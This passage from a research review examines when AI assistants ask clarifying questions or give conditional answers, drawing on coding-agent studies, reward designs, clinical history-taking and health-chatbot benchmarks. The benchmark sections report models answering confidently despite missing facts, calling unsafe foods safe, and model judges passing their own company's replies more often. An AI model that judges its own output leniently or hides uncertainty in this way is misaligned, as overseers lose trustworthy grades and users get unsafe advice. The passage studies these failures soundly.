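A developer can also change how often a system asks without retraining the model. Edwards and Schuster (2026), in *Ask or Assume?*, split a coding agent's work between two agents. One explores the software and edits the code, while the other follows its progress and looks for missing information. They tested the pair on real software problems with details removed, similar to those in Ambig-SWE. With Claude Sonnet 4.5, the pair solved 69.40% of the problems, compared with 61.20% for a single agent that could also ask.

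*When Coding Agents Should Ask Instead of Guess* (Vaughan, 2026), a summary of the paper for programmers, reports that Claude solved 54.80% of the problems when it couldn't ask questions and 70.40% when it had the full descriptions. The two-agent design therefore recovered nearly all of the loss. It asked questions on 68.8% of the problems, with an average of 3.06 on each. On the rest, it solved 76.9% and an agent that couldn't ask solved 77.6%, so it seems to have stayed silent mostly when it already had enough information.

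The number of questions depends heavily on the model. In the same design, the open-weight model Kimi K2.6 solved 69.40% of the problems, the same share as Claude, but asked more than three times as many questions overall. It asked questions on about 87% of the problems and averaged 8.71 questions on each of those.

The design did much worse in a later test by other researchers. *CONTRA* (Fang, Li and colleagues, 2026) used 419 incomplete programming tasks, each with a list of necessary questions, and 80 complete ones. Across four models, the two-agent design covered 23.6% of the necessary questions, and 33.0% of the questions it asked were useful, meaning that they were on the list and not already covered. A model working alone, with a prompt that let it ask questions, covered 19.3%, and 41.6% of its questions were useful. The extra agent therefore helped find slightly more of the gaps, but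 it also took up more of the user's time with unnecessary questions.

These results don't contradict the earlier ones, because an agent can repair software without asking every question on a list. The models in the later test also had a different task, writing a program from a description with no existing software to explore.

Fang and colleagues' method, CONTRA, tests more directly whether a question is worth asking. It writes two plausible answers to each candidate question and three programs for each answer. It then runs all six programs on the same inputs and keeps the question only if the two groups reliably produce different results, which comes close to testing whether the missing fact is decisive.

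CONTRA was the best method in the comparison, but it covered only 38.0% of the necessary questions, and only 45.4% of the questions it asked were useful. With GPT-5-mini, leaving out the program check lowered the useful share from 36.2% to 28.0% but raised coverage of necessary questions from 34.6% to 38.9%. The check takes a lot of computation because every question that reaches it requires six programs. It would also be harder to apply to medical advice, where a model would have to judge whether two texts give different advice.

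### Rewards for conditional answers and stated assumptions

Training can reward a model for giving conditional answers instead of asking questions. Saparina and Lapata's method rewards a model for covering the valid readings of an ambiguous request, and it outscored an earlier method that trains models to ask. On questions about short passages, its replies scored 83.0% for similarity in meaning to the reference answers, compared with 75.1% for the earlier method. The two methods used different base models, so the training may not account for the whole difference.

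The drawback is that the trained model often lists several answers when a question needs only one. When a question about a passage had only one meaning, 40.7% of the answers the model listed were correct, compared with 40.6% before training, so rewarding precision on clear questions had almost no effect there. It worked much better for database queries, where precision on clear requests rose from 18.8% to 74.7%.

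Berant, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Steerable Clarification Policies with Collaborative Self-play*, put guessing, branching and asking under a single reward:

*R* = accuracy − *α* × (number of questions) − *β* × (number of words in the final answer)

Accuracy is scored from 0 to 100, and the prompt specifies a penalty for each question, *α*, and each word, *β*, which a developer can set to suit a phone screen or a voice assistant. Suppose a guess would be 50% accurate, and either a question or a conditional answer with ten extra words would raise this to 90%. If the penalty is 20 per question and 0.7 per word, asking gains 40 − 20 = 20 and a conditional answer gains 40 − 7 = 33, so the model should give the conditional answer. If the penalty per word is 5, the conditional answer loses 10 and the model should ask. If the penalty per question were then above 40, guessing would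 be best.

The researchers trained Gemma 2 9B by having it talk to a simulated user under different penalties for asking a question, with at most one question per conversation. Before training, the penalties had little effect on the model's behavior, and it asked about 66.8% of ambiguous factual questions and 64.8% of clear ones. After training, it asked about 40.3% and 26.5%, and its answers to both kinds became more accurate. The 26.5% overstates the problem of needless questions, because a third of the settings had no penalty for asking. As the penalty rose from 0 to 20, the share of conversations in which the trained model asked a question fell from 54.8% to 18.3%.

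This reward still gives conditional answers generous scores. It penalizes their length, but the simulated user is told to pick out the part that matches its meaning, which amounts to assuming a reading rate close to 1, as in the REVOIR tests.

None of these methods directly rewards a model for stating its assumptions. Saparina and Lapata come closest, because their model writes the interpretation behind each answer. The reward depends only on the answers, although annotators judged that about 90% of the interpretations matched the answers given with them.

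The reward that Berant and colleagues use would discourage stating an assumption. Adding "I'm assuming you don't take a blood thinner" loses 5.6 points, at 0.7 for each of its eight words. It doesn't improve accuracy, because a user who does take one still has no correct answer. The reward is the same whether that user rejects the wrong advice or follows it, whereas the worked ibuprofen example scored rejecting it at 0 and following it at −100. For the added sentence to increase the reward overall, the reward would have to score harmful advice below no advice and include the chance that the user notices the warning.

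## How clinicians obtain missing facts and give conditional advice

Patients leave out decisive facts when they talk to doctors too, and medical schools teach a routine for finding them, called history-taking. The doctor starts with an open question, such as "What's brought you in today?", lets the patient describe the problem, and then asks for details. Ismail, Ahmad Azman and colleagues (2026), in *Development and expert evaluation of a culturally adapted large language model*, describe a simulated patient for medical students in Malaysia and divide the history into nine parts:

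- the presenting complaint, which is the symptom or worry behind the visit
- the history of that complaint, including when it began and what makes it better or worse
- past illnesses
- past operations
- medicines, including doses, side effects and whether the patient takes them as prescribed
- allergies
- illnesses in the family
- social history, such as work, smoking, alcohol and living arrangements
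- a quick check for symptoms in the rest of the body

A doctor who always asks about medicines will learn that a patient takes the blood thinner apixaban, even if the patient mentioned only a headache. This routine doesn't depend on the patient giving a clue, and in that way it resembles the checklist that helped models notice open decisions in Hu and colleagues' tests.

### How each answer changes the next question

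Doctors also choose questions that separate the explanations still in play. The table follows an invented patient who says "I've been getting dizzy."

| What the doctor learns | What it suggests | What the doctor asks about next |
|---|---|---|
| The patient feels faint, and the room doesn't spin | Blood pressure or the heart, more than the inner ear | When it happens |
| It happens on standing up, and began a week ago | Blood pressure that drops on standing, from a recent cause | Vomiting, diarrhoea, drinking too little |
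| None of these | Loss of fluid is less likely | Past illnesses and prescribed medicines |
| An irregular heartbeat and high blood pressure, with the same doses of apixaban and a blood pressure tablet for two years | The tablets alone don't explain a new problem, but apixaban makes bleeding more likely | Medicines bought without a prescription |
| Ibuprofen for a sore knee, every day for two weeks | Bleeding in the stomach | Black or tarry stools |
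| Black stools for several days | Probable internal bleeding | Nothing that would delay sending the patient to hospital |

Few people who complain of dizziness would think to mention their stools, and a doctor would have little reason to start there. If the patient says the room spins when they roll over in bed, the doctor would ask about hearing and head movements instead. If the dose of their blood pressure tablet went up last week, the doctor would suspect that first. A relative's sudden death at a young age would raise the possibility of an inherited heart problem. The social history affects what to do as well as what to suspect, because fainting is more dangerous for someone who lives alone or drives for a living.

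*Causal networks guiding large language models* (Alemi, Lybarger and colleagues, 2025) gives a small example of how one answer can make other questions unnecessary. The example uses three facts about a person who may have COVID-19: sex, excessive sweating and loss of smell. Each fact has two possible values or is unknown, which gives 3³ = 27 combinations. In the paper's statistical model, sex and sweating only help to predict loss of smell, so they stop mattering once the patient has said whether they can smell. That leaves 11 combinations, nine in which smell is unknown and two in which it is known.

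### How much of a diagnosis comes from the history

*Relative Contributions of History-taking, Physical Examination, and Laboratory Investigation to Diagnosis* (Hampton, Harrison and colleagues, 1975) examines how much doctors learn from the history. Physicians at a hospital outpatient clinic wrote down a diagnosis after reading the family doctor's referral letter and questioning the patient, and again after examining the patient. Two months later, the researchers compared these with the diagnosis the clinic had finally accepted. For 66 of the 80 patients, the diagnosis based on the letter and the history matched the final one. The examination helped physicians reach the diagnosis in seven patients, and laboratory tests helped in another seven.

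The figure of 66 patients overstates what questions alone can do. In 37 patients, the final diagnosis matched that of the family doctor, who may have examined the patient before writing the letter. Hampton and colleagues also left out 40 patients who came with diagnosed high blood pressure, because that diagnosis depended on a measurement. Counting them as diagnoses by examination would lower the share from 82.5% (66 of 80) to 55% (66 of 120). The 66 also seem to include four patients whose complaint nobody had explained after two months, since the three groups add up to all 80.

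The clearest evidence for questioning patients is that 34 patients' diagnoses changed after the clinic physician took a history. In 13 of these cases, the physician concluded that the family doctor's diagnosis was wrong. Hampton and colleagues warn against applying their results to emergencies, where physical signs may matter much more.

In later studies, how often the history led to the diagnosis varied with the patients. Benseñor (2003), in *Do you believe in the power of clinical examination?*, cites two of these studies. In a 1992 study by Peterson and colleagues at an American outpatient unit, the history led to the final diagnosis in 76% of patients. In Sandler's 1979 study of 630 patients, it was decisive in 56%. In India, *A study on relative contributions of the history, physical examination and investigations* (2000) found that the history led to the diagnosis in 77 of 98 patients.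 But among 243 patients with chest symptoms, the history gave the correct diagnosis in only 41%, according to a summary in *Effect of Supervised Students' Involvement on Diagnostic Accuracy in Hospitalized Medical Patients*.

Examinations and tests also serve purposes that these percentages don't measure. *The contribution of different components of the clinical encounter* found that they helped little in finding the correct diagnosis but did more to rule out the alternatives. In Hampton and colleagues' clinic, the examination made the physician more confident for 19 patients and less confident for six. A doctor who suspects a harmless cause from the history can therefore check for a dangerous one before sending the patient home.

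### How soon doctors interrupt

The opening question is useful only if the patient gets to answer it. In 1984, Beckman and Frankel reported that doctors redirected patients after a mean of 18 seconds, usually when the patient had mentioned one concern. Only one of the 52 redirected patients went on to finish their answer. Marvel, Epstein and colleagues (1999) point out in *Soliciting the Patient's Agenda* that this study covered just 74 visits to one inner-city practice, and that most of the doctors were still in training.

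Marvel and colleagues repeated the analysis with 264 visits to 29 experienced family doctors in the United States and Canada. The doctors asked about the patient's concerns in 75% of visits, but patients finished describing them in only 28%. Doctors redirected the conversation after 23 seconds on average. Patients who finished took about six seconds longer on average than those the doctor redirected, although people with little to say are also more likely to finish. Patients raised new concerns late in the visit 34.9% of the time when the doctor never asked about concerns, compared with 14.9% when the doctor did ask.

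In *Eliciting the Patient's Agenda*, Singh Ospina, Phillips and colleagues analysed 112 recorded visits from trials of tools that help patients choose treatments. Doctors asked about the patient's concerns in 40 visits (36%) and interrupted 27 of those 40 patients, after a median of 11 seconds. The patients they didn't interrupt spoke for a median of only six seconds, perhaps because many said only that they had no concerns. Singh Ospina and colleagues cite earlier studies in which patients who could talk freely spoke for a mean of 92 seconds.

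Singh Ospina and colleagues have weak evidence for their conclusion that doctors now interrupt sooner than in earlier studies. Their 11 seconds is a median, while the earlier 18 and 23 seconds are means, and a few patients who talk for a long time raise a mean much more than a median. One patient in their study talked for 234 seconds before the doctor interrupted. Many of the visits also concerned a known condition, such as diabetes or osteoporosis, so the doctor may have seen less need to ask why the patient had come.

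A doctor can interrupt and still be listening. Marvel and colleagues counted "Tell me more about your pain" as a redirection, even if the doctor later returned to the patient's other concerns. But the most common interruption in both studies was a closed question, one that invites a short answer. A model's clarifying question could also limit what the user says. If a user writes "I feel dizzy" and the model immediately asks whether the room spins, the user may answer that and never mention the ibuprofen.

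### What patients leave out of open answers

Even patients who get to finish speaking will leave things out. Alemi and colleagues compared two groups who had reported COVID-19 symptoms. One group, 822 patients, answered closed questions by choosing from menus, and the other, 80 university staff, described their illness in their own words. When the researchers looked for the same 19 facts in both sets of answers, 13% of the values were missing from the closed answers and 82% from the open ones.

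Among the open answers, 99% didn't mention diarrhoea or difficulty breathing, 95% didn't mention a sore throat and 63% didn't mention muscle aches. Only 9% left out the person's sex, but the instructions had specifically requested it.

People probably didn't forget most of these details. They describe the symptoms they have, so someone with normal breathing has no reason to mention it. But the reader can't tell from silence whether a symptom is absent or the person didn't think it was important. A closed question resolves this by asking the person to say yes or no.

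Predictions of who had COVID-19 were also worse with open answers. Alemi and colleagues scored each model by the chance that it ranked a random infected person above a random uninfected one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. Their statistical model scored 0.91 on the closed answers and 0.75 on the open ones, and a language model trained to imitate it fell from 0.88 to 0.76. The missing answers may not explain the whole drop, because the two groups were made up of different people and the researchers had built the statistical model from the group of 822.

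Alemi and colleagues suggest that a model let patients describe the illness and then ask only about missing facts that could change the advice. It could also tell patients what it has assumed about a symptom they didn't mention, such as fever. They don't recommend replacing conversation with a questionnaire, since long surveys make people give up.

### Conditional advice about what might happen

Doctors give conditional answers too, but usually about the future. Safety-netting is advice on what to watch for and when to seek help, such as "If it's not better in two weeks, come back." The term comes from the British doctor Roger Neighbour, who in 1987 proposed three questions for a doctor to consider after making a preliminary diagnosis. *Optimising GPs' communication of advice to facilitate patients' self-care and prompt follow-up* (Friedemann Smith, Lunn and colleagues, 2022) lists them: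 what should happen next if the diagnosis is right, what would show that it is wrong, and what the doctor would do in that case.

Nobody can know today whether a cough will clear up in two weeks, so the doctor has to give the patient conditional advice. The ibuprofen answer is different because whether the patient takes a blood thinner is already a fact, and a doctor can ask about it. Roughly, then, doctors ask about what the patient can report now and use conditions for what nobody knows yet. This practice gives less support to using a condition in place of a question, though a doctor can ask more easily than a chatbot because the patient is already in the room or on the phone.

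Two British studies recorded how general practitioners (GPs, or family doctors) give this advice. *Safety netting in routine primary care consultations* (Edwards, Ridd and colleagues, 2019) analysed 318 face-to-face consultations, and *Safety-netting communication during telephone consultations* (Edwards, Caddick and colleagues, 2026) analysed 96 calls.

| | Face to face, 2014–15 | Telephone, 2023–24 |
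|---|---|---|
| Consultations with safety-netting | 64.5% | 60.4% |
| Medical problems with safety-netting | 46.3% | 43.4% |
| Pieces of advice that included something specific | 47.2% | 64.5% |
| Pieces of advice with no timescale for seeking help | 77.7% | 64.5% |
| Problems where the notes recorded the advice given | 45.0% | 58.2% |
| Problems with planned follow-up | 67.2% | 64.5% |

Much of this advice was too vague to help a patient recognise danger. "Any problems, let me know" leaves the patient to decide what counts as a problem, whereas "If you cough up blood, come back" tells the patient which sign to look for. A chatbot that writes "I'm assuming you have no relevant medical conditions" creates the same difficulty, because the user has to know which conditions are relevant. The face-to-face patients asked a question about the advice for only about one in ten of the problems it covered.

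Patients can also misread the purpose of the advice. Friedemann Smith and colleagues reviewed 95 documents and found that patients often don't recognise safety-netting as a normal part of a consultation, and that some feel dismissed by it. They recommend that doctors explain why they are giving the advice, fit it to the patient, say when to worry and provide something to refer back to. These recommendations are plausible but rest on limited evidence about outcomes, since only two of the 64 research articles reviewed were randomised trials.

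### Whether patients remember the advice and follow it

In the telephone study, Edwards and colleagues asked patients whether the clinician had said what to do if the problem got worse or didn't improve. Of the 55 patients who had received such advice and answered the question, 69% said yes, but so did 37% of the 35 patients whose recordings contained no such advice. Some patients were probably guessing, or had confused the advice with a follow-up plan, so 69% overstates how many remembered it. The question also tested only whether patients remembered receiving advice, so someone could correctly answer yes but have forgotten which symptoms to watch for.

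In *The impact of teach-back on patient recall and understanding of discharge information*, Mahajan, Hogewoning and colleagues (2020) studied 483 patients leaving a Dutch emergency department with a new diagnosis. A researcher listened to what the doctor said, then asked the patient about the diagnosis, the treatment, the follow-up appointments and the symptoms that should bring them back. After an ordinary discharge, 41% of the patients who had heard about those warning symptoms couldn't fully repeat them minutes later, the worst result for any topic. Doctors also left out this topic most often, covering it with only 63% of patients, though nurses may have told some of the others while fitting a cast.

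*Video clips for patient comprehension of atrial fibrillation and deep vein thrombosis* says that patients who understand their discharge instructions are more likely to follow them, which is why remembering advice matters. But neither Mahajan and colleagues nor the telephone study checked whether patients who developed a warning symptom sought help, which is the step that protects them.

Trials with ill children come closer to measuring behaviour. *Effectiveness of safety-netting approaches for acutely ill children* (Burvenich, Bos and colleagues, 2024) combined 30 studies. Paper advice lowered the odds of a return visit by about a quarter compared with usual care. Parents may have coped better at home, or some may have stayed away when they should have come back. In one trial, the odds of taking antibiotics were 61% lower among families given paper advice than among those given usual care.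 Written advice can therefore change what people do, though this result concerns avoiding an unnecessary medicine rather than noticing a danger sign.

Videos, websites and spoken advice appeared to increase parents' knowledge, while paper advice had no clear effect. In one trial in the review, antibiotic prescribing fell by a small but clear amount where the paper advice was used. The effect of only having it available was smaller and could have been chance. Burvenich and colleagues rate the evidence on prescribing as low or very low certainty.

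### Having the patient repeat the advice

Teach-back is a way to check whether patients have understood advice before they leave. The nurse or doctor asks them to explain the advice in their own words, corrects any mistakes and explains again in different words if necessary. In *Safety-netting strategies for primary and emergency care*, Swedish patients, carers and clinicians worked together to design better safety-netting and included a teach-back question.

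Mahajan and colleagues introduced teach-back halfway through their study. The table shows the share of patients who couldn't fully repeat the advice.

| | Ordinary discharge | With teach-back |
|---|---|---|
| Warning symptoms, straight after discharge | 41.3% | 8.1% |
| Warning symptoms, 2–4 days later | 51.4% | 30.1% |
| Any of the four topics, straight after discharge | 49.0% | 11.9% |
| Any of the four topics, 2–4 days later | 53.1% | 34.1% |

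The immediate results overstate the method's benefit, because a nurse had just rehearsed the same four topics with the patient. The phone call a few days later is a better test, and there was still a difference of 21 percentage points for warning symptoms. But three in ten patients who had repeated the advice correctly or received a correction could no longer give it in full. Mahajan and colleagues compared patients who came between June and November 2018 with patients who came over the following months, rather than assigning patients to groups at random. Fewer of the later discharges in the study took place at busy times.

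Teach-back added an average of 1 minute 39 seconds to a conversation of just over three minutes. With a chatbot, it would take an extra turn, and many users would probably find it odd to repeat medical advice to a machine. A model could get some of the benefit by asking which part of a conditional answer applies to the user. For ibuprofen, though, that means asking whether they take a blood thinner, so the model might as well ask before giving the advice.

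### What doctors can do that a chatbot can't

A doctor can get missing facts from examinations and tests as well as from the patient's answers. The dizzy patient might not have noticed black stools, but a doctor could measure their blood pressure lying down and standing up, and order a blood test for signs of bleeding. Telephone GPs can't examine patients themselves, but they can arrange an examination. In five of the calls without safety-netting, the GP planned to see the patient in person the same day.

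Safety-netting is also rarely the patient's only protection. In the face-to-face study, GPs gave no such advice for 298 problems, but they planned a review, referral or test for 211 of them. Only four of the 96 telephone consultations had neither safety-netting nor follow-up. A GP who forgets to mention a warning sign may get another chance to notice it. A chatbot usually has no follow-up scheduled with the user, so a condition in its advice that the user overlooks may never come up again.

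Doctors can also read the medical record, which would normally list a prescription for apixaban even if the patient forgot to mention it or didn't know it was a blood thinner. The record may not include ibuprofen bought at a supermarket, so the doctor still has to ask about that. A chatbot with access to earlier conversations has a partial substitute for the record, but those conversations contain only what the user happened to type, as Roy Chowdhury and Garimella's study of ChatGPT histories illustrates.

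GPs gave more than nine-tenths of their safety-netting advice only in speech, and patients had to remember it for days or weeks. A chatbot's advice is in writing, so the user can check the condition about blood thinners just before deciding whether to take the tablet. Forgetting should therefore be less of a problem, but users can skip a written sentence more easily than one a doctor says to them. For both reasons, the recall figures from clinics are a poor estimate of how often users read a chatbot's conditional answer.

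## Tests of health chatbots given incomplete histories

Doctors learn to ask patients for their history, but a chatbot often works from whatever the user types. *Clinical knowledge in LLMs does not translate to human interactions* (Bean et al., 2025) reports a controlled study with 1,298 participants, which used three models and ten medical scenarios. Given the full text of the scenarios, the models named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases on average. Members of the public who worked through the same scenarios with the same models named one in fewer than 34.5% of cases, no better than people who used a source of their own choice.

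Missing facts are only one possible cause of this gap, because the participants also had to understand the replies and choose among the conditions the models suggested. Their scenario listed the relevant facts, which gave them an advantage over real patients. *What's Up, Doc?* describes real conversations in which the decisive fact came out late. One user asked how to lower a lab result and only later mentioned that a clinician had called it genetic, so there was little they could do about it.

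### Removing half of the message

HealthBench, a set of 5,000 health conversations from OpenAI, includes a theme called context-seeking, which according to *OpenAIs HealthBench in Action* (2025) tests whether a model notices that important clinical details are missing and asks for them. Clinicians wrote criteria for a good reply and assigned points to each, and a judge model checks replies against them. If a reply to the ibuprofen question could earn 7 points for asking about other medicines and 3 for giving the right dose, a reply that gave the dose and asked nothing would earn 3 of 10 points, a score of 0.3.

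In *Evaluating medical AI under missing information*, Afrasyab (2026) deleted the second half of the user's last message in 50 HealthBench conversations and had four models reply to what was left. A reply passed if it acknowledged that information was missing, expressed appropriate uncertainty or asked a clarifying question, and failed if it answered confidently as though nothing were missing. Most of the tests outside medicine were stricter, giving credit only for questions.

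All four models scored at least 0.91 out of 1 on the complete conversations. On the shortened ones, GPT-5.5, acting as the judge, failed 6% of the replies from Claude Opus 4.8, 14% of its own, 16% of those from Grok 4.3 and 28% of those from Gemini 3.5 Flash, a smaller model than the others. When Afrasyab combined the verdicts of four judges, all four models passed on 26 of the 50 messages and all four failed on three.

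In one of GPT-5.5's failures, a user who had given birth six weeks earlier asked for a three-month plan for mild postpartum depression. The model wrote a full plan in stages without acknowledging that it might lack important information. One of Gemini's failures is more debatable. The user's message broke off at "Is doing only 1 line of coke s", and Gemini pointed out that the question seemed incomplete, wrote what the user was probably asking and answered no. The judge failed the reply for being too definite, even though Gemini had stated its assumption and the user could easily correct it. Afrasyab acknowledges that the pass-or-fail standard can also penalise a sensible conditional answer.

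Many of the cuts were poor simulations of a user leaving out a fact. Afrasyab checked 33 of the shortened messages and found that 24 stopped in the middle of a word. Fourteen still contained enough information to answer, and seven were requests for rewriting or administrative help, where uncertainty about a diagnosis doesn't matter. A message that stops mid-word is also visibly incomplete, unlike the ibuprofen question. The models could therefore fail more often when the user's message reads as a finished question.

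Afrasyab argues that the failures don't come from a lack of medical knowledge, since the models answered 92% to 96% of 100 medical exam questions correctly. Afrasyab then removed the patient's description from those questions and added the option "There is not enough information to answer this question." Although the instructions mentioned that there might be an option like this, the models still picked a specific answer 10% to 20% of the time. Claude Opus 4.8 did so most often, although it had failed least often in conversation, so recognising missing information well in one format evidently doesn't guarantee doing so in another. In a larger run with 300 questions, Claude Opus 4.8 picked a specific answer 22% of the time, compared with 9% for Grok 4.3.

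The same method failed on a second set of exam questions, where the models picked a specific answer 86% to 92% of the time. Those questions were short, and many still made sense without the text that Afrasyab had removed, so answering them was often reasonable.

### How the results depend on the judge

GPT-5.5 ranked second in the conversation test when it judged its own replies. Afrasyab then had three more models judge all 200 replies and scored each model using only the judges from other companies.

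| Model | Replies failed by GPT-5.5 | Replies failed by other companies' models, on average |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 6% | 8% |
| GPT-5.5 | 14% | 30% |
| Grok 4.3 | 16% | 21% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 28% | 33% |

GPT-5.5 was the most lenient judge of the four, which accounts for part of the change. After allowing for leniency, Afrasyab estimates that GPT-5.5 passed its own replies about 10 percentage points more often than expected, but with only 50 conversations that difference could be chance. The evidence that judges favour their own company's model is stronger across all four companies, though still thin. In a test against the 23 other possible pairings of judges and models, the real pairing showed the most favouritism, which gives a *p*-value of 1 in 24 (about 0.04), the lowest possible in this test.

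Afrasyab also concludes that the order of the models changes only when GPT-5.5 is the sole judge. The figures don't quite support this, because GPT-5.5 comes last when Gemini 3.5 Flash is the sole judge. Claude Opus 4.8 comes first whichever model is the judge.

All four model judges were more lenient than the stricter of two independent clinicians. The two clinicians and Afrasyab, who is also a physician, rated 50 of the replies without knowing which model had written them. One clinician passed 52% and the other 70%, while the model judges passed 66% to 84% of the same replies. The stricter clinician failed about one in four of the replies that all four judges passed. By that clinician's standard, the failure rates in the table are much too low.

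The two clinicians agreed on only 74% of the replies. Afrasyab suggests they may have differed because it is reasonable either to ask before giving any advice or to give conditional safety advice while acknowledging the uncertainty. If so, part of the disagreement about which model is safest is about whether a model should ask first or give conditional advice.

### Telling a chatbot what to ask

*MediQ*, a 2024 benchmark, gave models incomplete clinical cases and let them question a simulated patient. Simply telling the models to ask clarifying questions made them perform worse, according to *Towards Better Health Conversations* (2025), which accompanied Google's experiments with a health chatbot called Wayfinding AI. Abbasian and colleagues describe the result more mildly, as no consistent improvement. They point out that this instruction requires one model to decide whether anything is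 missing, write the question, interpret the reply and judge when to stop. A mistake at any step could spoil the answer. The models in *MediQ* are now old, but newer ones, such as the coding agents in Ambig-SWE, have also responded unevenly to general encouragement to ask.

More specific instructions can help. *Evaluation of Prompt Design and Internal Reasoning in Chatbot-Based Medical History Taking* (Thawinwisan, Liu and colleagues, 2026) compared a short prompt with a detailed one. The short prompt told the chatbot to interview a patient, one question at a time. The detailed prompt told it to cover the usual parts of a medical history in order, from the main symptom to past illnesses, treatment, family history, smoking and alcohol. The study tested each prompt with and without the model's reasoning mode, in which the model works through intermediate steps before writing a question.

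Six people with no medical training played the patients in 66 written cases, answering "unknown" if the script didn't cover a question. Physicians had listed the relevant facts in each case, and three other physicians checked how many of them the chatbot asked about. The table shows the average percentage of those facts covered. The last row is a commercial symptom checker, made by the Japanese company Ubie, that asks fixed multiple-choice questions.

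| Chatbot | All facts | Past illnesses and current treatment | Family history | Social history |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detailed prompt with reasoning | 72.3 | 93.0 | 98.2 | 45.3 |
| Detailed prompt without reasoning | 59.8 | 36.0 | 7.1 | 12.0 |
| Short prompt with reasoning | 60.5 | 53.5 | 58.9 | 19.3 |
| Short prompt without reasoning | 54.0 | 45.6 | 21.4 | 21.1 |
| Multiple-choice symptom checker | 51.1 | 94.7 | 3.6 | 11.4 |

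For someone on apixaban, the column for past illnesses and current treatment matters most. The symptom checker did best there, despite its low overall score, which suggests that asking a fixed question about medicines is a dependable way to learn about them. With reasoning, the detailed prompt did almost as well, but without reasoning it did worse than the short prompt. Thawinwisan and colleagues report that chatbots without reasoning tended to stay on the topic that came early in the prompt. Each conversation ended after 15 turns, and the chatbot wasn't told of this limit, so it could use all its questions on the symptom and never ask about the patient's medicines.

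The chatbots scored low on social history because the detailed prompt mentioned only smoking and alcohol, whereas the physicians' lists also included facts about work and daily life. Average coverage across the five chatbots also varied by symptom, from 46% for nausea and vomiting to 78% for palpitations. A routine that suits one complaint may not suit another, although two cases per symptom are too few to show which routine suits which complaint.

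These results come from one small model, Qwen3-14B, and measure the questions it asked rather than the advice it then gave. *MediQ* measured whether the final answer was right. The two studies don't conflict, because a chatbot could cover more of the history and still draw the wrong conclusion from it.

### A separate program that chooses the questions

Abbasian and colleagues use a program, rather than the chatbot, to choose the questions and decide when to stop asking them. The program uses a knowledge graph, a database of medical concepts and the links between them.

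1. The program finds every diagnosis or risk in the graph that fits the user's message.
2. It asks about the fact that would best separate them.
3. It updates the list of possibilities after each reply and asks again if necessary.
4. It stops when one answer or a group of related answers remains, or when it can't narrow the list further.
5. The chatbot receives the original message together with the new facts and writes the reply.

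The program greatly increased the number of exact diagnoses the chatbots got right in synthetic cases with hidden symptoms, but it helped much less when a broad answer was enough. When no questions were asked, the five chatbots already put the right general category of illness first in 75% to 84% of cases, and the program raised this to between 89% and 91%. Many of the hidden symptoms were therefore not decisive for a user who only needs to know what kind of problem they have.

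In a second test, chatbots answered 487 questions about whether a food was safe to eat. The questions omitted the user's health condition, such as diabetes, pregnancy or a food allergy, but a simulated user revealed it when asked. The table shows each chatbot's share of correct answers and how many of the 186 unsafe foods it wrongly called safe.

| Chatbot | Right without asking | Right after asking | Unsafe foods missed without asking | Unsafe foods missed after asking |
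|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 88.3% | 89.3% | 22 | 14 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 81.3% | 91.8% | 42 | 6 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 89.5% | 90.3% | 5 | 26 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 83.8% | 86.9% | 8 | 8 |
| Mistral Large | 85.0% | 86.4% | 9 | 9 |

Abbasian and colleagues designed the questions so that nobody could answer them without knowing the health condition, but the results suggest that this only partly worked. Calling every food safe would have been right 62% of the time, and the chatbots were right 81% to 90% of the time without knowing the condition. They must often have been able to infer the answer from the food alone. This probably made the benefit of asking look smaller than it would be for a question like the ibuprofen one, whose wording gives no clue to the answer.

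Gemini 3.1 Pro's results show why accuracy alone is a poor guide. With the extra information from the questions, it was right slightly more often, giving about 25 fewer needless warnings but missing 21 more unsafe foods. If missing an unsafe food is at least 1.2 times as bad as a needless warning, Gemini did better without that information. Rewording the question without asking anything was even worse for two of the chatbots, raising the number of missed unsafe foods from 22 to 65 for GPT-5.5 and from 42 to 70 for Claude Opus 4.8.

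### Patients who volunteer little

Real patients differ in how much they reveal. *PersonaChatBench* (Deng, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested 20 models in the role of doctor on 200 clinical cases, each containing an average of 27 facts about the patient. Five simulated patients each presented every case, with the same facts but different ways of communicating. One was medically informed, trusting and forthcoming. Another was also trusting, but was private, short of time and unfamiliar with medical terms, and volunteered little.

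Each model's conversations about a case began with the same patient message and the same first reply, so later differences came from what followed. The simulated patients could also end the conversation, which many simulated users in other tests never do. Conversations averaged only four to five model replies, although the limit was 20.

The main score was the percentage of relevant questions on a list that the conversation covered. All 20 models scored higher with the forthcoming patient than with the hurried one, by an average of 7.1 points. The percentage of the patient's facts that came out differed more, by 15.9 points. Some of this reflects what patients said unprompted rather than how well the model asked. In one case, Claude Opus 5.5 scored 90 when the forthcoming patient volunteered examination findings, blood tests and a scan, and 55 when the less forthcoming patient withheld them.

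The next table shows scores out of 100 for five of the models. The last column shows how well each model met requests that patients made during the conversation, such as to keep it brief or explain a term.

| Model | Patient's facts revealed | Questions covered, hurried patient | Questions covered, forthcoming patient | Patients' requests met |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 64.4 | 54.9 | 63.1 | 99.7 |
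| GPT-6 Sol | 37.0 | 36.1 | 47.7 | 98.5 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 45.5 | 34.3 | 45.6 | 96.5 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 65.6 | 53.2 | 65.8 | 91.6 |
| MiniMax M3 | 70.6 | 60.6 | 62.7 | 80.1 |

GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna did nearly everything patients asked but learned less than half of the facts. The earlier GPT-5.6 Sol learned 61.7%, so a newer model isn't necessarily better at taking a history. In one consultation, a hurried patient wanted to focus on next steps, and GPT-6 Sol met that request in full but covered only 27% of the relevant questions. With a more forthcoming version of the same patient, it again met every request and covered 69%. MiniMax M3 had the best coverage of the 20 models but one of the lowest scores for meeting requests.

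A user who wants a quick answer about ibuprofen may be pleased with a model that never asks about their medicines. User ratings would tend to reward that model, for the same reason that raters may prefer an answer that looks complete over a clarifying question. A model could follow a request for brevity and save the user time while still asking one short question about blood thinners.

These patients were only rough imitations of real ones. GPT-6 Luna played most of them and did most of the grading. The hurried patient showed its assigned traits in only about a third of the places where they could have appeared. Each patient also combined several traits, so the results can't separate the effect of privacy from that of impatience or unfamiliarity with medicine. Trust alone seemed to matter little, since coverage was almost the same for patients who differed only in how much trust they began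 with. The request scores cover only some of the conversations, because the judge scored a request only if the patient had made one and the model had a chance to respond. GPT-6 Sol's 98.5 comes from 291 conversations out of 1,000 planned.

### Warnings that clinicians thought unnecessary

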